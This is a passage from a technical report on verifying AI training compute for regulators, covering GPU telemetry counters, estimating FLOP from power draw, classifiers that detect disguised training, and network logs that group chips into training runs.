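A reading begins in a register, a small piece of memory inside the chip. A circuit increases the register's value whenever a certain event occurs, such as a clock cycle in which part of the chip is busy. Power and temperature sensors store their measurements in registers too. The chip's firmware collects these values and passes them to the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip. A software library turns the driver's output into a named quantity, such as "GPU utilisation". A monitoring program requests that quantity and saves or sends it.

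| Stage | Who controls it | How a reading can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Register or sensor | The chip's designer | The measurement is inaccurate, or it counts a different event from the one the auditor has in mind |
| Firmware | The designer writes and signs it; the operator decides when to update it | An old version has a flaw |
| Driver | The operator | It returns altered values, or none |
| Library and monitoring program | The operator | They change readings or leave them out |
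| Storage and transmission | The operator | Someone edits the file or sends old readings again |

The manufacturer's signature should stop an operator from installing their own firmware, but it doesn't protect the readings after the firmware produces them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. They add that the firmware is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily check how it calculates the values.

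When a customer rents the chips, the provider can usually read the counters from the software that runs beneath the customer's. But some providers hand a whole GPU to the customer's virtual machine, where the customer installs the driver. The customer then controls much of what an operator would, so the provider's readings are weaker evidence.

### Three NVIDIA tools

Programmers and administrators read the counters on NVIDIA's chips with three main tools. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) reports basic readings of a chip's condition. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) monitors many chips at once and adds counters that show which parts of a chip are busy. Nsight Compute examines kernels one at a time. A kernel is a piece of a program that runs on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication.

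| Tool | What it reads | How often | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML | Utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic between the chip and the rest of the machine | Utilisation covers the last sixth of a second to one second | None measurable at one reading a second |
| DCGM | The same, plus how busy the chip's computing units are | Every second by default, every tenth of a second at most | Light enough for constant monitoring |
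| Nsight Compute | Detailed counts for each kernel, such as arithmetic done and bytes moved | Kernel by kernel, often in several passes | Jobs can take more than ten times as long |

The figure for NVML's effect comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). DCGM supplies the readings for NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service, according to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*. DCGM's activity figures are averages over an interval, which suits an auditor who wants a total.

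NVIDIA's *Profiling*, which documents an older version of DCGM, warns that some groups of counters share hardware, so a program cannot read them at the same time. DCGM can alternate between groups, but each value is then based on only part of the period. The resulting error should be small for a training run that does the same thing for weeks, and larger for irregular work.

Nsight Compute deals with the shortage by making several passes, each collecting different counters, as NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains. This gives the most detail but is impractical during a real training run.

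The first two tools now overlap, because on newer chips NVML also offers some detailed activity counters. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) saw no interference between these counters and NVIDIA's other tools. They also used four weeks of monitoring data from a working cluster, sampled once a minute.

### Why utilisation can read 100%

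"GPU utilisation" is the best-known of these readings and one of the least useful for measuring compute. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the sample period during which at least one kernel was running, so it doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel used.

An H100 has 132 computing units, called streaming multiprocessors. A tiny kernel that keeps just one of them busy produces a utilisation reading of 100%, even though the other 131 are idle. In large training runs, kernels often wait for data from another chip, and the reading can stay at 100% while they wait.

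DCGM's counters are closer to what an auditor needs. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes "SM active" as the fraction of cycles in which a computing unit has work assigned to it. "Tensor active" is the fraction in which the tensor cores are working. These circuits do the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training. For the tiny kernel, SM active would average less than 1%.

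The choice of counter can decide whether a run appears to cross a legal threshold. The invented Slurm job, with 16,384 H100s running for 294 hours, had an upper bound of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPU utilisation averaged 95%, the bound would fall only to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still well above the European threshold. If tensor active averaged 50%, the bound for 16-bit numbers would be below the threshold, at about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP plus a small amount for arithmetic done outside the tensor cores. With 8-bit numbers, the bound would double to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the tensor-active reading doesn't show which format was used.

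### How accurate the counters are

An auditor could estimate a counter's margin of error by giving the chip work whose size is known in advance. Multiplying two square matrices with 32,768 rows takes 2 × 32,768^3 operations, or about 7.0 × 10^13, which an H100 at its 16-bit peak would finish in about 0.07 seconds. The auditor could repeat the multiplication for an hour, calculate how busy the tensor cores must have been, and compare the result with the counter. The test would have to allow for changes in clock speed and might need to be repeated after a driver update.

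Posts on NVIDIA's developer forum give some reason for caution. *Why the utilization from kernel activity records is not equal to GPU* reports that utilisation calculated from records of when each kernel ran was always lower than NVML's figure. *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices* describes SM active readings above 100% on an A100 split into partitions, which is impossible because the metric is a fraction of time. A reply in *Questions on per-process GPU utilization* states that the figures for individual programs sharing a GPU are not accurate.

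These are users' reports rather than controlled tests, and they don't give a margin of error that an auditor could apply to a cluster of H100s. NVML's power readings have been tested better. Rahman and Tajdari found that, on one desktop card, the readings rose almost in step with the power drawn at the wall. A regulator that wanted to use activity counters in borderline cases would need comparable tests for each model of data-centre chip.

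### Telling training from other work

Counters too coarse to measure FLOP may still show what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether NVML's readings are enough to distinguish training from other work, even when someone tries to hide the training.

The researchers recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its machine. None of these contains a model's weights or its data. The 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised; 352 were inference; and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

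The classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Using 30 seconds of readings at a time, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on runs it had not learned from. It missed about 1% of the samples taken during training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. At that rate, a site with 16,384 chips running no training would have about 500 chips flagged at any moment. An auditor could reduce false alarms by combining readings over hours and across chips, but this would help less if the same few kinds of work kept causing the errors.

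Rahman and Tajdari trace the result to physics. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference, and therefore uses much more energy. An operator can move that energy around but cannot avoid using it. However, NVML doesn't report how many tokens the chip processed, so a monitor that relies on it cannot check the ratio directly.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is not enough to identify training either. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training had ratios within the range typical of training. One reason is that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, much as it does in training. The classifier therefore relies partly on patterns over time, such as regular cycles in power draw.

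The signals also worked on new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4%. This is better evidence about new chips than about new kinds of work, because many of the same workloads ran on several GPU models.

#### Results against disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of strategies for disguising training, and in each round they retrained the classifier to catch the new ones. To measure how well it handled an unfamiliar strategy, they trained it without one family and then tested it on that family.

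Average accuracy on these unseen strategies was 95.2%. It fell to 92.2% when the average included "white-box" strategies, in which the evader knows how the classifier works. Against the white-box strategies alone, accuracy averaged 87% for one family and 43% for the other. Once the classifier had examples of a strategy, it detected every case. A regulator would therefore benefit from keeping its classifier secret and updating it often, though secrecy would make it harder for monitored companies to challenge a mistaken flag.

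The 43% figure is for light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a finished model. The figure is less worrying under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than under a ban on all training. Disguised training across several GPUs, which is closer to a large run, was detectable in at least 99.6% of cases. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. But the only traffic among their nine signals is PCIe traffic, so the classifier could have picked up NVLink traffic only through its effects on other readings.

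The largest tests used eight GPUs in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on thousands of chips to be at least as distinctive, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from these experiments. The tests used only NVIDIA chips and disguises written with PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit. A developer whose engineers write their own low-level code might disguise its workloads better.

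These results all assume that the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the driver doesn't need to disguise training if it can change the readings instead. The study therefore supports monitoring by a cloud provider that controls the driver on the machines it rents out. It supports monitoring a developer in its own data centre much less, unless the chip protects the readings.

### Using detailed counters to check a model's size

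More detailed counters can also reveal information about a model's size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses readings from Nsight Compute to check claims about model size during inference. A model's dimensions determine how much arithmetic each kernel does and how many bytes it loads, so the counts limit how large or small the model could be.

The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests for two gaming GPUs and the H100. They test whether the checker accepts true claims and rejects false ones when the claimed minimum or maximum is set 25% below or above the model's true size. Such a check could help an auditor because the parameter count is one of the two numbers in the model formula for training compute.

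Rahman and Tajdari put WAVE's accuracy with 24 counters at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%. They caution against comparing this accuracy with that of their own method, since WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference rather than between inference and training. With that overhead, a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. If training slowed down as much, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take over a year even at the lower figure. An auditor could use WAVE only for brief samples, and would then need some assurance that the model in the sample was the one that ran the rest of the time.

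### Testing a chip without trusting it

No current GPU keeps a trustworthy record of its own use, according to Monfared and colleagues. They note that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that its manufacturer can no longer see how it is used after the sale. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) reports that existing tools give users no way to share performance data with chip makers while keeping their applications private. NVIDIA's optional fleet service gives the company only a partial view of chips in use.

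Monfared and colleagues ask what an auditor could learn if neither the machine nor the GPU were trustworthy. In their approach, the auditor's computer sends the GPU a task and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer takes longer. They tried four kinds of task, on an H100 and on the older and smaller T4:

- **Hash puzzles.** The GPU tries inputs until one produces a hash below a set value. Luck makes the times vary widely, so the auditor needs many answers.
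- **Sequential calculations.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed up a chain. The times are much more consistent, and they respond mainly to work outside the tensor cores.
- **Matrix multiplications.** These occupy the tensor cores, and the auditor can check the answer without repeating the whole calculation. On the H100, larger language models running at the same time caused longer delays.
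- **Memory tests.** The auditor fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on it.

The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data, an H100 took over 350 milliseconds longer to answer when the data was in the machine's ordinary memory instead of the GPU's. Running a model with 72 billion parameters caused a visible delay because the model and the test data did not both fit in the GPU's memory.

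The first three kinds of test use extra power and slow down other work when they run continuously. The memory test barely affects speed or power, but it takes up most of an H100's memory, which would be unacceptable on a chip meant to be training a large model. It is better suited to chips that an operator has declared idle, where it could help with compute accounting by showing that no large model occupies them.

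A delay shows that something else is competing for the chip, but not whether that work is training or how many operations it involves. Monfared and colleagues have not set cut-off times or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. They also propose using small differences in rounding to identify the model of GPU that answered. Two H100s would round the same way, so a correct answer does not prove which one produced it.

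### What a trustworthy reading requires

Timing tests therefore supplement protected counters but do not replace them. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier needs three protections to work against an operator, and the operator's own software cannot provide them.

The monitor must take each value from a source the operator cannot alter. A secure area at the edge of the chip's firmware could supply the readings. Another option is secure boot, in which each layer of firmware checks the next before starting it. If the counter keeps a total over weeks of work, it must also resist being reset, as O'Gara and colleagues propose.

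The chip must also sign each reading in a way that shows it is new, because yesterday's reading still has a valid signature and could be submitted again today. The usual protection is for the auditor to send a fresh random number that the chip includes in what it signs, so old readings will not contain the right number.

The auditor also has to verify the monitoring software, including the classifier and the code that prepares its data. Genuine readings are of little use if someone has replaced the classifier with one that labels all work as inference. Attestation can show which version is running, provided the auditor can compare it with the approved version.

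NVIDIA's newer chips already sign evidence about their firmware. They could be extended to sign usage readings too, but they would have to sign the readings before they reach the driver.

Even then, an auditor would have to trust the chip's designer and the security of the protected area. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken such areas on ordinary processors, and that NVIDIA's own version is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers protected areas promising for monitoring but leaves open whether their security assumptions are acceptable. A domestic regulator might accept those assumptions, but a rival state would have less reason to. It might prefer its own instrument, such as the current probe that Kimpson used in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from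 GPU Supply Current* (2026), which takes readings outside the chip, where the operator's software can't reach it.

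## Estimating training compute from electricity use

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so a meter on the power supply gives some evidence of how much work the chip did, regardless of what its software reports. A short formula converts energy into FLOP, but some of its inputs are hard to determine.

### From energy to FLOP

Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy. One watt (W) is one joule a second, so a chip that draws 700 W for an hour uses about 2.5 million joules. Only part of this goes into arithmetic. Chips also draw power when idle and when they move data to memory or to one another, and fans and voltage converters take a share:

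energy measured = idle + memory + network + overhead + (FLOP × joules per FLOP)

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

FLOP = (energy measured − idle − memory − network − overhead) ÷ joules per FLOP

A meter supplies the first term, and the auditor can measure the idle power when the chip is running no jobs. The auditor calibrates the other values by running jobs with a known number of operations and finding the best fit.

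The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours. At 700 W, the H100's maximum rated power, that comes to:

70,000,000 hours × 700 W = 49 GWh, or 1.76 × 10^14 joules

This covers the chips alone. Suppose that each chip uses 100 W of its 700 W for idling and another 100 W for memory, network and overhead. The remaining 500 W amounts to 35 GWh, or 1.26 × 10^14 joules. If calibration puts the cost of an operation at 1.26 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), the estimate is 10^26 FLOP. The example uses the cost that gives the right answer. A real auditor would have to find it, and the same 49 GWh can represent quite different amounts of computation:

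| Circumstances | Computation for 49 GWh |
|---|---|
| H100s at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit numbers | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| A100s, the previous generation, at 400 W each | 0.55 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit numbers, if each operation costs 31% less | 1.45 × 10^26 |
| A site meter reads 49 GWh, and cooling and other overhead add 20% to the chips' use | 0.83 × 10^26 |

Utilisation also affects the estimate, but less than it affects one based on chip-hours, because a chip usually draws less power while waiting for data than while computing. Subtracting idle energy therefore corrects for some, but not all, of the differences in utilisation.

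### What one operation costs

The 31% in the table comes from an A100. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) had the chip multiply matrices of known size while they varied the number format, the values in the matrices and where the chip kept the data. The chip's total energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ.

Energy use depended most on the number format, which changed it by a factor of up to 13.5. The values changed it by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. The location of the data changed it by only 4%, although location would probably matter more for work that uses memory heavily. An auditor who knows that a job used 16-bit numbers can still only narrow the figure to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, and a power meter doesn't show which values the chip multiplied.

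Real training uses a narrower range of values than these tests did, so an estimate for an honest developer should be off by less than a factor of two.

### A test on two V100s

In 2026 a researcher tried the whole method on a machine with two V100s, NVIDIA GPUs from 2017. The estimator read the power draw of both GPUs twice a second, along with memory activity and the traffic between them. It had no access to the training code.

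The workloads were 88 configurations of a small language model, which differed in features such as the number of layers and the length of the text. The researcher ran each configuration ten times. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated the formula on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. A software tool calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

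The median error was 15.1% with all three inputs and 12.9% with power alone, so the other two readings made the estimate slightly worse. A small neural network using all three inputs had a median error of 10.4%.

The researcher considers the power-only result encouraging because an auditor would need only power meters. But the test may make the method look more accurate than it is. All 88 configurations used 16-bit numbers and kept the GPUs active at least 80% of the time, so two of the factors that most affect the estimate were nearly constant. Measuring more chips would not necessarily make the estimate more accurate, because the chips in a large training run all do much the same work and their errors would tend to go in the same direction.

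The researcher then tried to mislead the estimator with five strategies, each limited to twice the normal GPU-hours. The strongest raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low, which would make a run of 10^26 FLOP look like 0.59 × 10^26. The neural network was the most accurate on honest work and the easiest to mislead. In another test, the program that detects when a job starts and stops recorded one run as four, which suggests that an auditor should add up energy across jobs before comparing the total with a threshold.

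These figures are weak evidence about a modern cluster because the chips were old, there were only two of them, and the models trained on random tokens instead of text. The power readings came from the GPUs' own sensors, on the assumption that the operator could not alter them. One person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it. That person knew more about the estimator than most operators would, but may have missed strategies that a separate team would have found.

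An earlier version ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer that draws at most 25 W. The tests covered 21 configurations, all with 32-bit numbers, and included no attempts to falsify the estimates. The mean error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the random splits the estimate for at least one workload was off by more than 10%.

### How much hidden work a meter can miss

An auditor may also have a declaration to check, and want to know how much undeclared work could have run alongside it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive a limit for this. They assume that the auditor has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, in the declared format. The meter then raises no suspicion unless it shows more energy than that work could possibly have used. If the work was in fact cheaper, the difference could have powered something else:

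hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of cost per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free. On the A100, the energy per declared operation varies by 1.09 pJ, the overhead power varies by 41 W, and the least energy-intensive hidden operation uses 0.51 pJ. In the worst case, the number of hidden operations could be 1.16 times the number the chip could do at full speed in 16-bit format over the same period. The ratio can exceed one because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

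That limit deliberately favours a cheat by setting every uncertain quantity to the cheat's best case at once. Its lowest-energy operations also multiply only zeros, which would not train a model. In a trial on a second A100, hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity without making the energy reading look suspicious.

An auditor can lower the limit with more checks and assumptions:

| What the auditor adds | Hidden work, as a share of capacity |
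|---|---|
| Confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| A rerun of the declared work on trusted hardware, with the original chip's clock speed and data location known | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
| An assumption that the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, because a chip running at a different speed also runs at a different voltage, which changes the energy used by every operation. No method of reading the clock from outside is ready for use. Without one, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about one.

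The example cluster of 100,000 H100s could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at peak speed. If the A100 shares applied to it, 41% of capacity would be about 10^26 FLOP, enough for a whole undeclared frontier run. Even 5.9% would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The shares may not apply to this cluster, since Kimpson and colleagues tested only A100s, did not control the clock speed, and have no version of the limit for a whole site. But the comparison suggests that a percentage that looks small for one chip can be too large for a frontier cluster.

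### Three places to measure

The auditor can measure power with the sensor on the GPU's circuit board, a probe on the cables supplying one GPU, or a meter on the electricity supply to the whole site.

| | Board sensor | Probe on one GPU | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Power of the GPU board | Current in the supply cables | Everything on site, including cooling |
| Readings per second | About 10 on an A100 or H100 | 200,000 to 10 million in recent tests | About 10 |
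| Accuracy of total energy | Mostly within 5%, with gaps in time | None from the probes in those tests, which miss steady current | Good for the site, worse for the chips' share |
| Who controls the reading | The operator, through the driver | The auditor | The auditor or the electricity company |

#### The board sensor

The board sensor costs nothing extra, and researchers know its faults fairly well. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested it on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern. For the 20 GPUs they could physically access, they also compared the sensor's readings with those of an external meter.

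NVIDIA's documentation gave the sensors' accuracy as within 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the power drawn. It was mostly within 5%, which would be up to 35 W on an H100 at full power. If every sensor in the example cluster read 5% low, the estimate would fall by 7%, because the auditor would still subtract the full 200 W per chip for idling and overhead. The errors differed from card to card, so they might partly cancel across thousands of chips. Each card's readings rose almost exactly in line with its true power, so an auditor could correct a sensor after testing it once against a good meter.

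The sensor also measures power only part of the time. On the A100 and H100, the instantaneous reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only 25 of them. With a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting pauses, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the load, reduced this to below 5%. These gaps should matter less over weeks of training, when the sensor can sample every part of the cycle, than in short calibration tests. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes researchers making test programs run orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings.

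None of this helps if the operator alters the readings, which reach the auditor through the same driver as the chip's other telemetry.

#### The facility meter

A meter on the site's supply avoids that problem, but it also measures electricity that the chips don't use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, or 1,000 W per chip. At that rate, the meter would record 70 GWh for the example run, including 21 GWh for cooling, other parts of the servers and similar uses. An auditor who estimated those uses at 25 GWh would underestimate the run's compute by 11%.

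A load of 10 MW doesn't identify a site as an AI data centre, since other industrial sites draw as much. Monitoring through the electricity company also requires the company's cooperation and misses any power the site generates itself. Facility meters are therefore best suited to declared sites, where the auditor can meter every supply line, including those from generators.

### Recognising training from outside the chip

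Several recent experiments instead use power to find out what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari did this with the chip's own telemetry. An external probe gives the auditor only one signal, compared with nine from the telemetry, but it is much faster.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later version of the H100. They collected 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary work covered 17 language models and 25 other activities, such as sorting and copying data. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was still about 95% with one reading for every 256 in the original recordings, so an auditor could probably use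 a cheaper instrument.

Training is recognizable mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't occur in inference. This step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip draws less power during it than during the steps around it.

Four strategies produced the disguised recordings. They slowed training by 28–69% on the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. A classifier that had never seen a disguise caught 30–100% of the training, depending on the strategy. After learning from any three of the strategies, it caught at least 99% of the training disguised with the remaining one, except when that was a form of light fine-tuning. It caught 48–88% in that case, and an extra rule that looks for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%.

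Such a classifier may not recognise ordinary work that its designers left out. The inference recordings contained only prompt-reading and no text generation. When Kimpson ran two published versions of the classifier on new recordings from an H200, one flagged every sample of legitimate prompt-reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one hidden training run completely.

#### Learning only the declared work

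Kimpson's own method needs no examples of cheating. The auditor records the work the operator has declared, fits a model to those recordings alone, and treats anything unlike them as suspicious. Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200, where the declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. When it monitored the chip continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes that counted in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for only about half an hour, so the false-alarm rate at a busy site could be much higher.

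The method depends on a good reference recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of declared work, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. For example, when the reference included no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted recording is worse because the monitor can fail silently. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one hidden run entirely and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

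An auditor would therefore have to control how the reference is made and spread it over several days, since a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The auditor would also have to test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work, because the corrupted monitor still raised an alarm for ordinary training. All the AI work in these tests used one model with 168 million parameters, and a data centre that serves many models would need a much larger reference. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing would also set it off.

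#### Training seen from the site's meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a slow meter for the whole site could also detect training. In a large run, thousands of chips alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, and the researchers' detector tracks the drift.

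On simulated data, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed only two readings a second. Runs using the most effective of eight disguises escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of them. In small-scale training tests, that disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%, which would increase total energy use.

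These numbers are promising for such a simple instrument, but nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle of about a second can also trigger it.

### Sorting work and counting it

Success at recognising training is weak evidence that a method can total its FLOP, because a classifier needs only the shape of the signal, while a FLOP count depends on its size. Gargiulo and Kulp designed their classifier to ignore how large the current was, and neither their probe nor Kimpson's measures voltage or the steady part of the current. Both can therefore detect training on a chip without providing the energy figure that the FLOP formula requires. A 20% error would not cause a classifier to confuse training with idling, but it can move a run's estimated FLOP across a legal threshold.

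Classification also has to work on many chips at once to help estimate total training compute. An auditor who knows that one chip was training doesn't know how many others were part of the same run. Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 GPUs would be a large undertaking, and a facility meter can't show which chips a job used.

Energy totals are most useful for ruling out training runs that would have needed more energy than a site used. A site that used only 1 GWh in a year could not have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, because each operation would have had to use only 0.036 pJ, less than a tenth of the lowest energy per operation measured on the A100. Energy totals can also expose a large error in another record. If the chips' counters showed 0.6 × 10^26 operations for the example run and a trusted meter showed 49 GWh, each operation would have used 2.9 pJ instead of the expected 1.8 pJ. Low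 utilisation or missing operations might explain the difference. The auditor would have good reason to ask about it, but couldn't determine the cause from the power readings alone.

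## Finding out which chips worked together

Suppose that 10,000 chips each did 10^22 FLOP in a year. If they all worked on one model, its training compute was 10^26 FLOP. If they worked in groups of ten, they could have trained a thousand models with 10^23 FLOP each, all far below the European threshold of 10^25. Each chip's total is the same in both cases. A job code would distinguish the two cases, but the operator assigns it. Records of which chips exchanged data are better evidence, because chips can't train a model together without communicating.

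### The traffic that training produces

In a typical H100 server, eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink at up to 900 gigabytes (GB) a second each. Some newer systems extend NVLink to all 72 GPUs in a rack. Across a building, data travels through network cards, cables and switches at around 100 GB a second, according to Baker and colleagues.

Developers divide a training run to suit these speeds. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe three methods, which a large run can combine:

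| Method | What the chips exchange | Where the traffic usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism: several chips share each calculation | Very large partial results | Inside one server |
| Pipeline parallelism: each chip holds some of the model's layers | Activations in one direction and gradients in the other, in small, equal amounts many times a step | Between servers |
| Data parallelism: each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data | Gradients, in large bursts at the end of each step | Between servers |

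Gradients are the numbers used to adjust each of a model's parameters during training. A model with a trillion parameters produces about two terabytes of gradients per training step, at 16 bits per gradient. The work is divided among the chips in the same way throughout a job, so the same chips exchange similar amounts of data at every step.

### From logs to candidate runs

Existing counters don't show who a chip's partners are. The PCIe readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, for example, don't show where the data went. An auditor would need a more detailed log, and could use it as follows:

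1. When two chips connect, each proves its identity with a key held in its hardware. A network address isn't enough, because the operator assigns it.
2. Each chip records the other's identity, the bytes sent and received, and the start and end times.
3. The auditor compares both ends. If one chip recorded sending 400 GB, its partner should have recorded receiving 400 GB.
4. The auditor draws a graph in which each chip is a point and each link is a line weighted by the bytes exchanged.
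5. The auditor removes the weakest links and finds the groups of chips that are still connected, directly or through other chips. Groups that persist over time are candidate runs, and the auditor adds up their chips' operations.

No AI chip on sale keeps such a log. For the first step, Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could check one another's certificates, signed by the auditor. Alternatively, a cluster's main processor could sign a list of the chips it controls. Encryption or occasional challenges could then confirm that the same chip is still at the other end of the connection.

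The log would be fairly small. If each chip has 50 partners, and each partner adds one 100-byte record per hour, the records for the example cluster of 100,000 chips would total about 350 GB over 29 days.

#### An example with eight chips

Eight chips, A to H, run two jobs for three hours. The table shows the gigabytes that each pair exchanged:

| Link | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
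| A–B | 410 | 405 | 408 |
| B–C | 398 | 402 | 400 |
| C–D | 404 | 399 | 401 |
| D–E | 407 | 403 | 406 |
| E–A | 400 | 404 | 399 |
| F–G | 120 | 118 | 121 |
| G–H | 119 | 122 | 120 |
| E–F | 0 | 300 | 0 |

In the first and third hours, the graph has two separate groups, A to E and F to H. In the second hour, a transfer from E to F joins all eight chips. If the auditor counts only links that appear in every hour, the two groups remain separate. At 40% utilisation, chips A to E did about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP and chips F to H did 1.3 × 10^19. Treating them as one job would give 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which overstates the larger job by 60%.

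The auditor should still ask what the 300 GB was. It may have been a routine copy of a dataset, or a partly trained model that F, G and H went on training, in which case both groups' operations belong to the same model. The graph can't show which it was, but a fingerprint of the weights might.

### A test on 2,880 GPUs

Jiang and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, have already grouped chips in much this way. They wanted to help a cloud provider find network faults without access to its customers' code. Their system uses network switch records of each transfer's source, destination, size, start time and duration. If two GPUs communicate, the system puts them in the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch.

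The system found 19 training jobs in one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed them with the teams that ran them. On five other jobs, each with 1,024 GPUs, the system distinguished links carrying pipeline traffic from those carrying data-parallel traffic, with no errors after a clean-up step.

The system can also reconstruct when each training step ended. In a test on one job with 1,024 GPUs, its timeline differed from the job's own records by no more than 0.3%. An auditor could count the steps to check the number of tokens a developer declares. A run with 16.7 trillion tokens, at 50 million tokens per step, should show about 334,000 steps.

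This is good evidence that switch records are detailed enough to group chips at an honest site. But the test covered only training jobs, so it didn't measure how often false alarms would occur on a cluster that also serves users. The grouping rule assumes that chips in different jobs never communicate, and the merging rule would presumably combine two jobs that shared the same servers. The operator also controls the switches and their records.

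### Recording on the chip or in the network

Instead of relying on the operator's switch records, an auditor could use protected logs on the chips or install network taps, which are separate devices that copy the traffic on a cable.

| | Log on the chip | Switch records | Network tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links covered | All, including those inside a server | Those that pass through a switch | Usually those between servers |
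| How the auditor identifies a chip | By its key | By its network address | By the cable and the address |
| Who controls the record | The chip's protected hardware | The operator | The auditor, under the operator's supervision |
| Availability | Future chips only | Now | Could be added to existing sites after development |

Baker and colleagues consider two positions for a tap. A tap beside the chip could record the chip's exchanges with memory or with other GPUs over NVLink. But these links carry terabytes a second, NVLink is proprietary, and the memory comes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. A tap on a server's network card or on a switch would be easier to build, but it would miss everything that happens inside the server.

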